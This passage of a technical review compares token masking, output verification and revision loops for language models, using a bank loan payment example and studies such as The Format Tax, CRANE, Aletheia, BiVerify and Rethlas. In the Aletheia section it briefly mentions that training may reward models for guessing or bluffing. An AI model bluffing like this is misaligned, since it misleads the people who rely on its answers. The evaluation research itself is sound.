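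| | Original draft | After the edit | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | £393.33 | £365.06 | £365.06 |
| Total interest | £2,160 | £2,160 | about £1,142 |
| Total to repay | £14,160 | £14,160 | about £13,142 |

The edit made a wrong but consistent draft contradict itself, because 36 payments of £365.06 come to about £13,142. A customer comparing loans by total interest would still use a figure nearly twice what it should be, and the correct payment beside it makes the mistake look more credible.

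Measures that reward small edits do not discourage this. Changing £393.33 to £365.06 alters four characters, so a 400-character response with that edit would score 0.99 on the character part of RARR's preservation measure. Correcting the other two figures as well would lower the score slightly.

An edited response therefore needs a second check that covers the whole response. If the bank's verifier checked only the changed figure, it would approve a response that contradicts itself. For standard loans, a program can multiply the payment by 36, subtract the £12,000 and compare the result with the stated interest. Better still, the program could fill in all three figures from one calculation.

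*LLM with Guardrails*, an example in the documentation for Conductor, a tool for running multi-step workflows, checks a response again after editing it. A judge reads the draft and, if it breaks the policy, writes an instruction for repairing it. A larger model, told to "change nothing else", applies the instruction, and the judge checks the repaired answer. If that fails too, the workflow refuses to answer.

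The example has two weaknesses for a bank. Its judge never reads the customer's question. This protects the judge from malicious instructions in the question, but the judge also misses violations that only an exchange classifier could catch. The workflow also returns the original answer and the repaired one in separate fields, so a developer who displays the field called "answer" would show customers the draft that the judge rejected.

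Even a thorough second check only detects the contradiction and does not resolve it. The underlying mistake in the loan draft is using flat interest, which makes everything calculated from it wrong, including any advice that depends on it, such as a remark that interest adds 18% to the cost. Tracing and correcting all of these errors takes most of the work of writing a new draft, and the editor has more chances to miss something. Regeneration is therefore usually better for a fault in the reasoning, while editing suits faults that nothing else depends on.

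### Edits guided by exact diagnostics

An editor does better if it knows exactly what is wrong. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this on railway system designs in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*. A metamodel is a formal description of the parts a design may contain and how they may connect. A language model filled in the design's settings, and ordinary programs checked the result against the metamodel, six railway rules, and the original task.

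Each failed design then went through two separate repairs. In the first, the language model reviewed its own work against the rules. In the second, it received the programs' diagnostics, including which rule the design broke, where, and what local changes were possible. Both repairs allowed at most two rounds, and each round could change at most six fields.

| Designs that passed every check | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
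|---|---|---|
| First design | 23 of 72 | 18 of 24 |
| After the model's own revision | 29 of 72 | 22 of 24 |
| After revision with diagnostics | 51 of 72 | 22 of 24 |

With Luna, repairs using diagnostics fixed 28 designs, while the model's own revisions fixed 6. The repairs using diagnostics also used 28% fewer tokens. With Terra, which made fewer mistakes initially, the two methods did equally well, although 24 runs are too few to rule out a difference.

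Luna's improvement may not be due to diagnostics alone, because that version of the system also rejected any edit that broke a requirement the design already met. Without such a rule, an editor can fix a violation by removing something the task needs. For example, it could satisfy a safety rule by switching off a railway route that the task requires to stay open.

The failures show how hard it is to edit a design whose parts depend on one another. After repair with diagnostics, 20 of Luna's designs still broke the same rule about the signals at the boundary between routes. In 16 of these, the system rejected the proposed edit because the edit would have made another check fail.

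Faults that the researchers planted in correct designs were much easier to repair. Luna fixed 141 of 144 damaged railway designs with diagnostics, and 129 by revising on its own. In a separate test on car software, it repaired all 85 planted faults in one round. A planted fault leaves the rest of the design sound, so a correct version is only a few changes away, which may not be true when a model makes its own mistake. Tests that plant errors in good responses can therefore overstate how well an editor will work in use.

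Ma and colleagues also tried one round of repair on structured answers to questions about which country's courts could hear a case. Of 62 answers that went to repair, 40 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, as judged against reference answers by two graduate students in the field.

### Aletheia

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical research, edits a faulty solution or starts again depending on how serious the fault is. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a generator that writes a candidate solution, a verifier that criticises it in ordinary language, and a reviser that edits it. All three use the same version of Gemini Deep Think. They continue until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit on attempts.

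A flowchart by Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, gives the route for each verdict:

| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Correct | The system releases the solution |
| Minor fixes needed | The reviser edits the solution, which goes back to the verifier |
| Critically flawed | The generator starts again |

Every edit inside this loop therefore gets a second check. If no solution passes, Aletheia can report that it found none.

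Feng and colleagues found that when verification was a separate step that left out the model's earlier reasoning, the model noticed flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest two possible reasons. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long reasoning trace may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

The results depended heavily on the difficulty of the problems.

| Test | Problems | Solutions returned | Correct |
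|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 30 | 29 | 98.3% average score |
| PhD-level exercises | Not stated | Fewer than 60% | More than 82% |
| First Proof, two versions of Aletheia | 10 | 6 from each version | 9 of 12, one disputed |
| Open Erdős problems | 700 | 212 | 63 of the 200 that experts could grade |

On the olympiad set, Aletheia scores 95.1% if the unanswered problem counts as zero, compared with a previous best of 65.7%. In December 2025 it attempted the Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a weaker model. Even after its verifier had filtered out most attempts, 137 of the 200 gradable solutions were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The other 13 were useful, though mathematicians had already published several of them. A verifier that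 checks only the steps of a proof can miss a misread question, because every step may be valid.

The three-part design still seems to help. Deep Think alone, with the same underlying model and about twice the computing power, solved 8 of the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. The comparison favours Aletheia, however, because the researchers chose only problems it had solved.

First Proof is a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research, released in February 2026 with about a week to answer them. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on different underlying models. Together, the two versions solved six problems by majority expert opinion, although two of seven experts considered the proof for Problem 8 incomplete. Both versions returned nothing for the other four. The count of six uses the better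 solution to each problem, as chosen by people.

After Aletheia had finished, Gemini 3 Deep Think graded each solution as correct, fixable or wrong, and rewrote the fixable ones. It rejected one solution as wrong and rewrote version A's answers to Problems 5 and 7, which then went straight to human experts. The answer to Problem 5 was correct, but the one to Problem 7 had a critical flaw. Both of its arguments relied on the same claim about symmetries of geometric spaces, and that claim does not hold without further assumptions. More careful rewriting could not fix the proof because the fault was in its central idea.

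Version B found a correct proof of Problem 7 in a separate attempt. That fits the argument for starting again when the reasoning is wrong, though B also used a different underlying model. It was hard to tell which of the two proofs to trust. Feng and colleagues at first guessed that B's proof was wrong too, and an AI checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) failed to validate it in three runs.

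Newer mathematical systems keep better records of what they have checked. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes several, including Danus and RMA. In Danus, parallel workers share a graph of facts that an independent verifier has reviewed. RMA stores past revisions and unresolved problems. If such a record also shows which claims depend on which, an editor that changes one claim can find the others it has to revisit.

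## Whether token masking harms reasoning

Checking, regenerating and editing all let the generator write its draft freely. That freedom is worthwhile only if a mask would have made the draft worse, and researchers have disagreed about this since 2024. Their results are easy to misread because using a mask usually also means prompting for a particular format, which may leave the model less room to work through the problem.

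### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of getting structured answers. These were JSON mode (a provider's setting meant to ensure valid JSON), prompts that asked for JSON, XML or YAML, and having models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer. The reasoning tasks were school arithmetic, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps.

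Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as format restrictions tightened. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. But JSON mode often matched or beat free text on classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model generated its answer before any reasoning.

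Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that guarantees a given schema.

| Task | Free text | Format request only | JSON mode | Guaranteed schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The guaranteed schema did better than the plain request on all three tasks, although the gaps are similar to or smaller than the variation between differently worded prompts. If masking were the main cause of the damage, the guaranteed schema should have done worse.

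In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the masking engine Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the structured and unstructured prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt also questioned using a second model to extract answers from free text. On one set of stored responses, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the extracting model and 61% with a more flexible pattern, so the choice of extractor could matter more than the format.

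Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored 78% against 77% for unstructured output in arithmetic, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. These results are weak evidence that masks help. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point gap is about six answers. .txt also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells structured generation. The last-letter schema required exactly four capital letters, so it restricted which answers were valid as well as how they were formatted.

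The criticism of the prompts has held up better. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post from outside the company, called the rebuttal "very compelling", although its title still supports the original concern. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) identified more faults in the 2024 prompts. Some had the model pick one of "four" choices but listed seven, and some worked examples were unrelated to the task.

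### A grammar with no room for working

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, gave a theoretical reason why some masks must do harm. Their proof covers grammars that permit only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". It runs as follows:

1. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces a token, however long the question is.
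2. A finite set of permitted answers has a longest member. The number of tokens is therefore limited, and so is the total number of calculations in sequence.
3. A model under this limit can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, using gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on.
4. Some problems appear to lie outside TC⁰. One is to decide whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. If TC⁰ contained this problem, it would contain a whole larger class called NL, which complexity theorists widely believe to be false.
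5. Written working removes the limit, because the model can use each token it writes when it computes the next. For any step-by-step computation, there is a model that can carry out *t* steps by writing *t* tokens.

For the loan question, a mask that allowed only a number would force the model to calculate 1.005^−36 without writing out any steps. A prompt that gets the model to reply with one word imposes the same limit. A grammar that allows free working before a restricted answer avoids the problem. A JSON schema with a free-text "reasoning" field before the "answer" field already has this form, so the proof does not apply to it.

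Banerjee and colleagues tested models on word problems that ask for a formula instead of a number. Their method, CRANE, lets the model write its working without the mask and applies it only between the special brackets the model puts around a formula. The table shows four of their nine models.

| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, masked | Working, no mask | Working, masked formulas (CRANE) |
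|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

When the prompt did not ask for working, the mask changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points across the nine models. The low scores in the masked column therefore come mainly from the missing working. With working, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than unmasked generation, partly because more of its formulas were valid. Most of its tokens went to the working. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated about 27 tokens with a mask and no working, and 159 with CRANE.

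### Separating the prompt from the mask

Most operators leave the model room to reason, so the practical question is whether a mask still harms performance when they do. In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. Models answered each question freely, then with a prompt that asked for a format, then with the same prompt and a mask. The drop in performance between the first and second conditions is the effect of asking for the format, and any further drop in the third is the effect of the mask.

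The experiments covered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four API-only models. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The reasoning tests were 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and MATH-500.

For the open-weight models, the format request lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, test and format. The request alone accounted for 24 of these, the request and the mask both contributed in 12, and the mask alone accounted for 3. The mask also raised the share of responses in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

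Asking for JSON may make a model worse at mathematics because it changes how much the model writes. Of about 110,000 pairs of responses, 71% were shorter in the structured version, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most, in either direction, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without token masking.

The scoring method also affected the measured loss on MATH-500. The average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers and 6.6 when a language model judged them, because the program missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from scoring errors rather than worse reasoning.

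The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the change in MATH-500 accuracy when the format was JSON.

| Model | Free text | Request only | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The mask nearly doubled the loss for the two Qwen models and SmolLM3 but made almost no difference for the other two models. An operator therefore has to test the particular model and format.

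The masks in this study applied to the models' written reasoning as well as their answers, which may explain some of the larger losses. The XML grammar banned the characters "<" and ">" from the text, so a model could not write an inequality with the usual symbols. JSON requires an extra backslash before every backslash in the text, and mathematical notation contains many of them. A mask intended to control only the format can therefore also constrain the reasoning.

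Recent closed models did much better. With a format request but no mask, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average than in free text. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. A JSON mask did not lower Haiku's or Grok's scores.

JSON masks also did little harm to GPT-5.4 nano, but XML masks lowered its MATH-500 score by 59.4 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for structured output in JSON only. Because the newer models' training is not public, nobody outside the companies can tell whether their resistance to harm from masking comes from specific training or from general ability.

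### Complicated schemas and small budgets

The schemas in *The Format Tax* were simple. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a more complex one, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step, a check of each step and the final answer. Fan did not test token-level masks, so the results only cover the effect of asking for the format. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of longer instructions, Fan also wrote a detailed prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table gives accuracy on 100 hard competition problems.

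| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score fell mostly because it ran out of tokens. Nearly half of its JSON responses hit the 2,048-token limit, and with a limit of 8,192 its score rose to 84.0%. This helps explain why Haiku did so badly here but well under the simpler schemas. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and a larger one barely helped it, so its lower score must have another cause. Fan suggests that keeping track of fields, brackets and quotation marks competes with reasoning.

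A lighter schema, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, avoided most of the damage. Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o mini 58.3%, about as well as in free text. But GPT-4o fell from 56.3% in free text to 17.0% when the JSON held only an answer, the kind of loss that Banerjee and colleagues' argument predicts.

Fan concludes that models with spare capacity can follow a format without reasoning worse, but the evidence about strong models is less secure. On competition problems from 2020 to 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when answering in JSON, a net loss of seven answers out of 133 that was not statistically significant. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the heavy schema, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes this drop to a change in the provider's service, but it would have affected an operator renting the model whatever the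 cause.

### Why masking only the answer cannot lower accuracy

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues gave a proof, a few lines long, for the case where masking starts only after the model has finished its reasoning.

Suppose the correct answer consists of T tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, each computed from the prompt, the finished working and the answer so far. Without a mask, the probability of the whole answer is

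P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

At each step, masking divides the probability of every permitted token by Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens. If the mask permits every token of the correct answer, then

P_mask(answer) = (p₁ ÷ Z₁) × (p₂ ÷ Z₂) × … × (p_T ÷ Z_T) = P(answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing by it cannot lower the probability of the correct answer. That probability stays the same if the model assigns no probability to forbidden tokens along the way, and otherwise it rises.

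Suppose that without a mask, the bank's assistant would write the correct payment, 365.06, with probability 0.30. At the first digit, the mask permits tokens that hold half of the probability. After "365.06", it permits tokens that hold 90%, because the model might have added another digit. The mask removes nothing at every other step, so the probability of the correct payment rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67.

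The conclusion also holds if the system always takes the most probable token. If the model would have written the correct answer without a mask, each token in that answer was already the most probable one, and it remains so when the mask removes other tokens.

The proof assumes that the working is fixed, so it does not cover a change of prompt or a constraint on the reasoning. The mask must also permit the correct answer, which the bank's minimum payment would exclude for an interest-free loan.

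A further condition, easier to overlook, is that the proof counts an unmasked answer as correct only if it follows the required format. Suppose the mask bans the pound sign, and without the mask the model would write "£365.06" 60% of the time, "365.06" 10% and "393.33" 30%.

| | No mask | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| £365.06 | 60% | 0 |
| 365.06 | 10% | 25% |
| 393.33 | 30% | 75% |
| Correct, if software accepts only plain numbers | 10% | 25% |
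| Correct, if a pound sign is acceptable | 70% | 25% |

The mask more than doubles the share of correct answers when software needs a plain number, but cuts that share by almost two-thirds when a person reads the response. The proof covers only the software case. A bank that can easily strip out a pound sign should do that, or have the mask allow the sign, before forcing the model away from the format in which it usually gives the right answer.

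### What the constraints gained and lost

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on reasoning tasks and used an eleventh to convert answers into the required format. On school arithmetic with answers in JSON, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. But only 0.2% of its unmasked responses counted as valid, so the gain mostly reflects compliance with the format. Typical failures in the study included correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which software could extract with a line or two of code.

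Lee and colleagues instead accepted correct answers in any format, and the mask then lowered scores by 1.6 points. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. An operator has much more to gain from a mask if its software rejects every deviation from the format than if it tolerates small ones.

The gains from validity constraints are harder to attribute to strict scoring. The table shows results on the last-letter task when models reasoned freely before answering. The validity constraint required an answer of exactly four letters.

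| Model | No mask | Format mask | Format and validity mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Llama's gain of 17.4 points was the largest. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly found the letters o, y, a and a, but the model then wrote "oya". The mask did not let the answer end after three letters, so the model added the missing "a". In other cases, the mask removed a stray letter or the spaces between letters.

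The model made all these errors while copying an answer it had already found. A validity constraint is much less useful when the working is wrong, and it can make an error harder to notice. Suppose the bank's mask requires a payment above £333.33 and the assistant is about to write 36.51, with the decimal point in the wrong place. The mask forbids a decimal point after "36", so the model might write 365.10 instead. A customer would probably question a payment of £36.51, but not one of £365.10.

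The reasoning constraint forced each model's reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step". On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, Qwen3.5-4B fell 6.6 points, from 62.2% to 55.6%, while three other models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points. Scores typically varied by two to six points between runs, so these results do not establish that the phrase helps or harms any of the four models, and they give an operator little reason to force it.

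### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If token masking harms the reasoning steps, the obvious remedy is to constrain only the final answer. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

A model can answer in free text and leave the formatting to a second call, either to the same model or a different one. Lee and colleagues found that this second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 combinations and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model write a hidden reasoning trace before its structured answer raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points, but significantly reduced it in 11 combinations, mostly on logic puzzles.

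Formatting in a second pass also worked better for prose. A judge model's rating of Qwen3-32B's writing fell by 6.8 points when the model wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and converted the text afterwards. The gap remained when the model used hidden reasoning.

*Thinking Before Constraining* introduced In-Writing, a method that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces the marker that would normally end the response. The engine then switches on the mask, and the model has to add its answer in the required form, such as `{"answer": 365.06}`. An earlier version also switched on the mask whenever the model wrote an opening curly bracket. In arithmetic, this could cut the working short, and it reduced accuracy by more than 30%.

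Reddy and colleagues proposed draft-conditioned constrained decoding in 2026. The model writes a draft without token masking, then generates the structured answer under a mask with the draft in its context. This resembles using a second pass to format the answer, with a mask added to that pass.

The October study allows a direct comparison of three designs in school arithmetic, all with format and validity masks.

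| Design | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | Tokens written | Qwen3.5-9B accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON with a reasoning field | 63.4% | 129 | 91.9% | 184 |
| In-Writing | 75.8% | 201 | 93.9% | 285 |
| Second formatting pass | 74.8% | 190 | 92.6% | 259 |

JSON with a reasoning field used the fewest tokens and was the least accurate, which fits the finding that structured formats shorten a model's written reasoning. The accuracy gap was 12 points for the smaller model but only 2 for the larger one. In the arithmetic test, In-Writing was the most accurate for eight of the nine models and tied with the JSON design for the other, Gemma 2 9B. On the last-letters task the order varied, and for Qwen3-8B the JSON design was the most accurate.

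The token counts understate how much processing a second pass requires because they cover only the text that the models write. The formatting model also has to read the whole first answer before converting it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues estimate that a second pass nearly doubles total token use. In-Writing typically added 5 to 20 tokens in the original experiments, although a more complicated schema would need more.

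A prompt alone can achieve part of the same effect. When Fan told models to think first and format afterwards, Haiku recovered about 80% of the accuracy it had lost to the heavy schema, and GPT-4o mini recovered about 87%.

### A formatting pass is not a verifier

A second formatting pass resembles generate-then-verify because it adds a model call, but it only copies the answer into another form. If a draft charges flat interest and arrives at £393.33, a perfect formatting pass returns `{"payment": 393.33}`. A verifier would have to judge whether £393.33 is right and be able to reject it. The accuracy gained from a second pass comes mainly from letting the first call reason freely, so it does not show that models are good at checking each other.

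The formatting step can also change the answer. A second pass and In-Writing start from the same reasoning, yet their final answers sometimes differ. On one version of the last-letter task, this difference alone made In-Writing's accuracy up to 11.8% higher. Some changes are helpful, as when a model concluded "Helga" and the masked step correctly wrote "A", the letter of that option. But formatting can also make a correct answer wrong, so a verifier should check the structured output that the system will release, not only the text before it.

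### What a comparison at equal compute would settle

These studies mainly compare masking with a single unmasked draft. An operator choosing between masking and a retry loop, which checks each draft and tries again if it fails, needs a comparison in which both use the same amount of computing. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* argues that retry loops multiply costs, add seconds or minutes of delay and may never succeed. How far this holds depends on how often the generator breaks the format.

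*The Format Tax* reports that 55.7% of drafts are valid without a mask and 92.2% with one. If each attempt is independent, a valid response takes an average of 1.8 drafts without a mask and 1.08 with one. The unmasked loop would therefore generate roughly two-thirds more text to avoid a loss of 1.6 points. But a model that gets the format right 98% of the time would need only 2% more drafts than a perfect one, which would largely remove the objection that the loop generates too much text.

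A fair test of token masking against generate-then-verify would give both designs the same generator, prompt and total number of tokens, including the verifier's input and output. Both would let the model reason without a mask, since masking the reasoning would put token masking at an avoidable disadvantage. The results would count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a generate-then-verify loop can refuse, while a single masked draft always gives an answer.

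The test should also include a design that combines masking with generate-then-verify. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B could write an arithmetic answer with In-Writing in about 285, leaving about 715 for a verifier or more drafts. If that did better than spending the same tokens on retries to fix the format, masking would be worth using even for an operator who mainly relies on a verifier. If the results were equal, a model that seldom breaks the format would not need a mask. For rules about meaning or correctness that no mask can express, results would still depend on how well the verifier judges answers.

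## Whether a second model can judge complex reasoning

A second model is worth adding only if it recognises mistakes that the generator makes. The main reason to expect this is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The bank's assistant needs the repayment formula to find the monthly payment on the loan, but a verifier can check a payment just by adding 0.5% interest to the balance and subtracting the payment each month. A payment of £365.06 leaves the balance within 20p of zero after 36 payments. A payment of £393.33 clears the loan in the 34th month, so that figure must be wrong.

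The verifier loses this advantage if it also calculates flat interest. The 36 payments of £393.33 then match the loan plus £2,160 of interest, so the verifier approves a wrong answer.

### Where checking is hard

A long proof can fail because of one bad step, and the verifier has to find that step without being told where it is. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tested whether models can do this on 21 proofs that experts had already judged, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole accepted 2 of the 10 invalid proofs. Both made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look careful and rigorous.

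The paper's own method makes the model write out every step in more detail and state which facts come from the proof and which from elsewhere. A proof passes only if the model can justify every step. The method accepted none of the ten invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones, a false rejection rate of 27%. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that the false acceptance rate is zero, because a verifier that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about one time in eighteen.

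One of the rejected proofs assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent its elements. Specialists in that field assume this by convention, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it, and the model did not add the assumption. A bank's verifier could likewise reject a correct payment if its instructions didn't state that the bank always quotes nominal rates.

Other tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence amounts to a personal recommendation, have no answer to check against. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two models from different families label the same responses. Their labels gave similar rates of refusing harmless requests but quite different rates of complying with harmful ones. When judges disagree about a question like this, one may be wrong, or the rule may be unclear.

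Mistakes shared by the generator and verifier affect both kinds of task. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models similar to themselves, which suggests that a generator is the worst choice to verify its own output.

### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models may not reliably improve their answers without dependable outside feedback, according to the summary in *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Tyen and colleagues narrowed the problem down in 2024 when they found that models often missed a mistake in a piece of reasoning but could correct it once told where it was.

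Zou and colleagues compared newer methods on 170 competition mathematics problems. They used four models and ran three of them both with and without "thinking" (a reasoning trace before the answer). The table gives accuracy for the first answer, for self-criticism with Self-Refine, and for their own method, BiVerify.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | BiVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 44.1% | 50.6% | 71.2% |
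| DeepSeek-Flash, thinking | 88.8% | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-Pro | 38.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.9% | 39.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking | 50.6% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 36.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 37.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Average | 45.6% | 52.2% | 65.7% |

Self-Refine uses no outside feedback and still raised the average by 6.6 points, so the 2023 warning no longer holds as a general rule. It does hold for the strongest model, DeepSeek-Flash with thinking, which is usually right, so revision has more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. All seven earlier methods in the comparison lowered its accuracy, to between 77.6% and 88.2%.

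BiVerify checks each answer in two directions. The backward check tests the final answer against the conditions in the question, for example by calculating whether payments of £393.33 would clear the loan in 36 months. The forward check goes through the working in order and looks for the first claim that does not follow. The same model does both, but it can use programs for exact calculation. If a check fails, the model revises either the answer or the check. A revised answer must pass both checks again, with at most four checks in all.

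Across all seven settings, BiVerify corrected 261 of 647 wrong answers and changed 22 of 543 right answers to wrong ones. The forward check alone corrected 210 and the backward check alone corrected 119, so each caught some errors that the other missed.

The study also allows a rough estimate of the verifier's two error rates. The first answer passed both checks immediately in 421 cases, and about 81% of those answers were right. BiVerify immediately passed about 80 of the 647 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 12%. About 200 of the 543 right answers failed at least one check, a false rejection rate of 37%. These rejections did little harm because the model nearly always kept the right answer or returned to it.

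Some of the gains may come from giving a model that runs without thinking the chance to reason for longer, rather than from better checking. Turning on thinking raised DeepSeek-Flash's first-answer score from 44.1% to 88.8%, well above the 71.2% that BiVerify achieved without it. With GPT-5.4 mini, BiVerify scored higher, at 70.6% compared with 50.6% for low-effort thinking. BiVerify used an average of 28 model calls and 534,000 tokens per problem with DeepSeek-Flash. Zou and colleagues limited most methods to the same number of rounds but not the same number of tokens, so their comparison does not establish which method performs best for a given number of tokens.

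### Rethlas

Rethlas, an open-source system for research mathematics, separates the two roles by controlling what each one reads. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, introduced it, and one of its developers describes the current version in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). It works in a loop:

1. The generator writes a candidate proof as a series of lemmas, or intermediate results, each with its own proof. The last item is the theorem in its exact original wording.
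2. A new instance of the verifier reads the written proof and its references, and nothing else.
3. The verifier lists critical errors and gaps, and suggests repairs.
4. If either list contains anything, the generator revises the proof and submits it again. The system accepts a proof only when both lists are empty.

The generator keeps its context from one round to the next, so it can build on partial results and avoid routes that have already failed. It also keeps searchable notes. The system blocks literature searches in every other round to balance independent reasoning with learning from published work.

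The verifier starts with a fresh context each time so that the generator's reasoning trace cannot influence it. Liu compares it to a journal referee, who has no stake in the proof, and argues that self-checking reduces errors only slightly. Feng and colleagues had noticed the same benefit from separate verification in Aletheia. But in Ju and colleagues' experiments, the generator and verifier usually ran on the same model, GPT-5.4. A fresh context can stop a model from being swayed by an argument it has just written, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

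Liu compares Rethlas with the same or a closely related model working alone in its web interface at the strongest setting.

| Problem | Model alone | With Rethlas |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| Whether certain polynomials have only real roots | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 4 hours 59 minutes |
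| The Manin constant conjecture in number theory | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra, with a stricter verifier: correct proof without guidance |

Three problems chosen by a developer of the system cannot show how often it helps. Rethlas also gives the generator a theorem search engine and written advice on strategy, so most of its success may not come from the verifier.

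The verifier made at least one mistake in these runs. The algebraic groups proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas requires the generator to quote in full any result it cites. The generator instead cited a survey article whose version of the theorem leaves out the part the proof needs. The verifier missed this, although it was supposed to check that each cited result matches what the proof requires. The mistake did little damage because the theorem is true.

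### Why one loop is not enough

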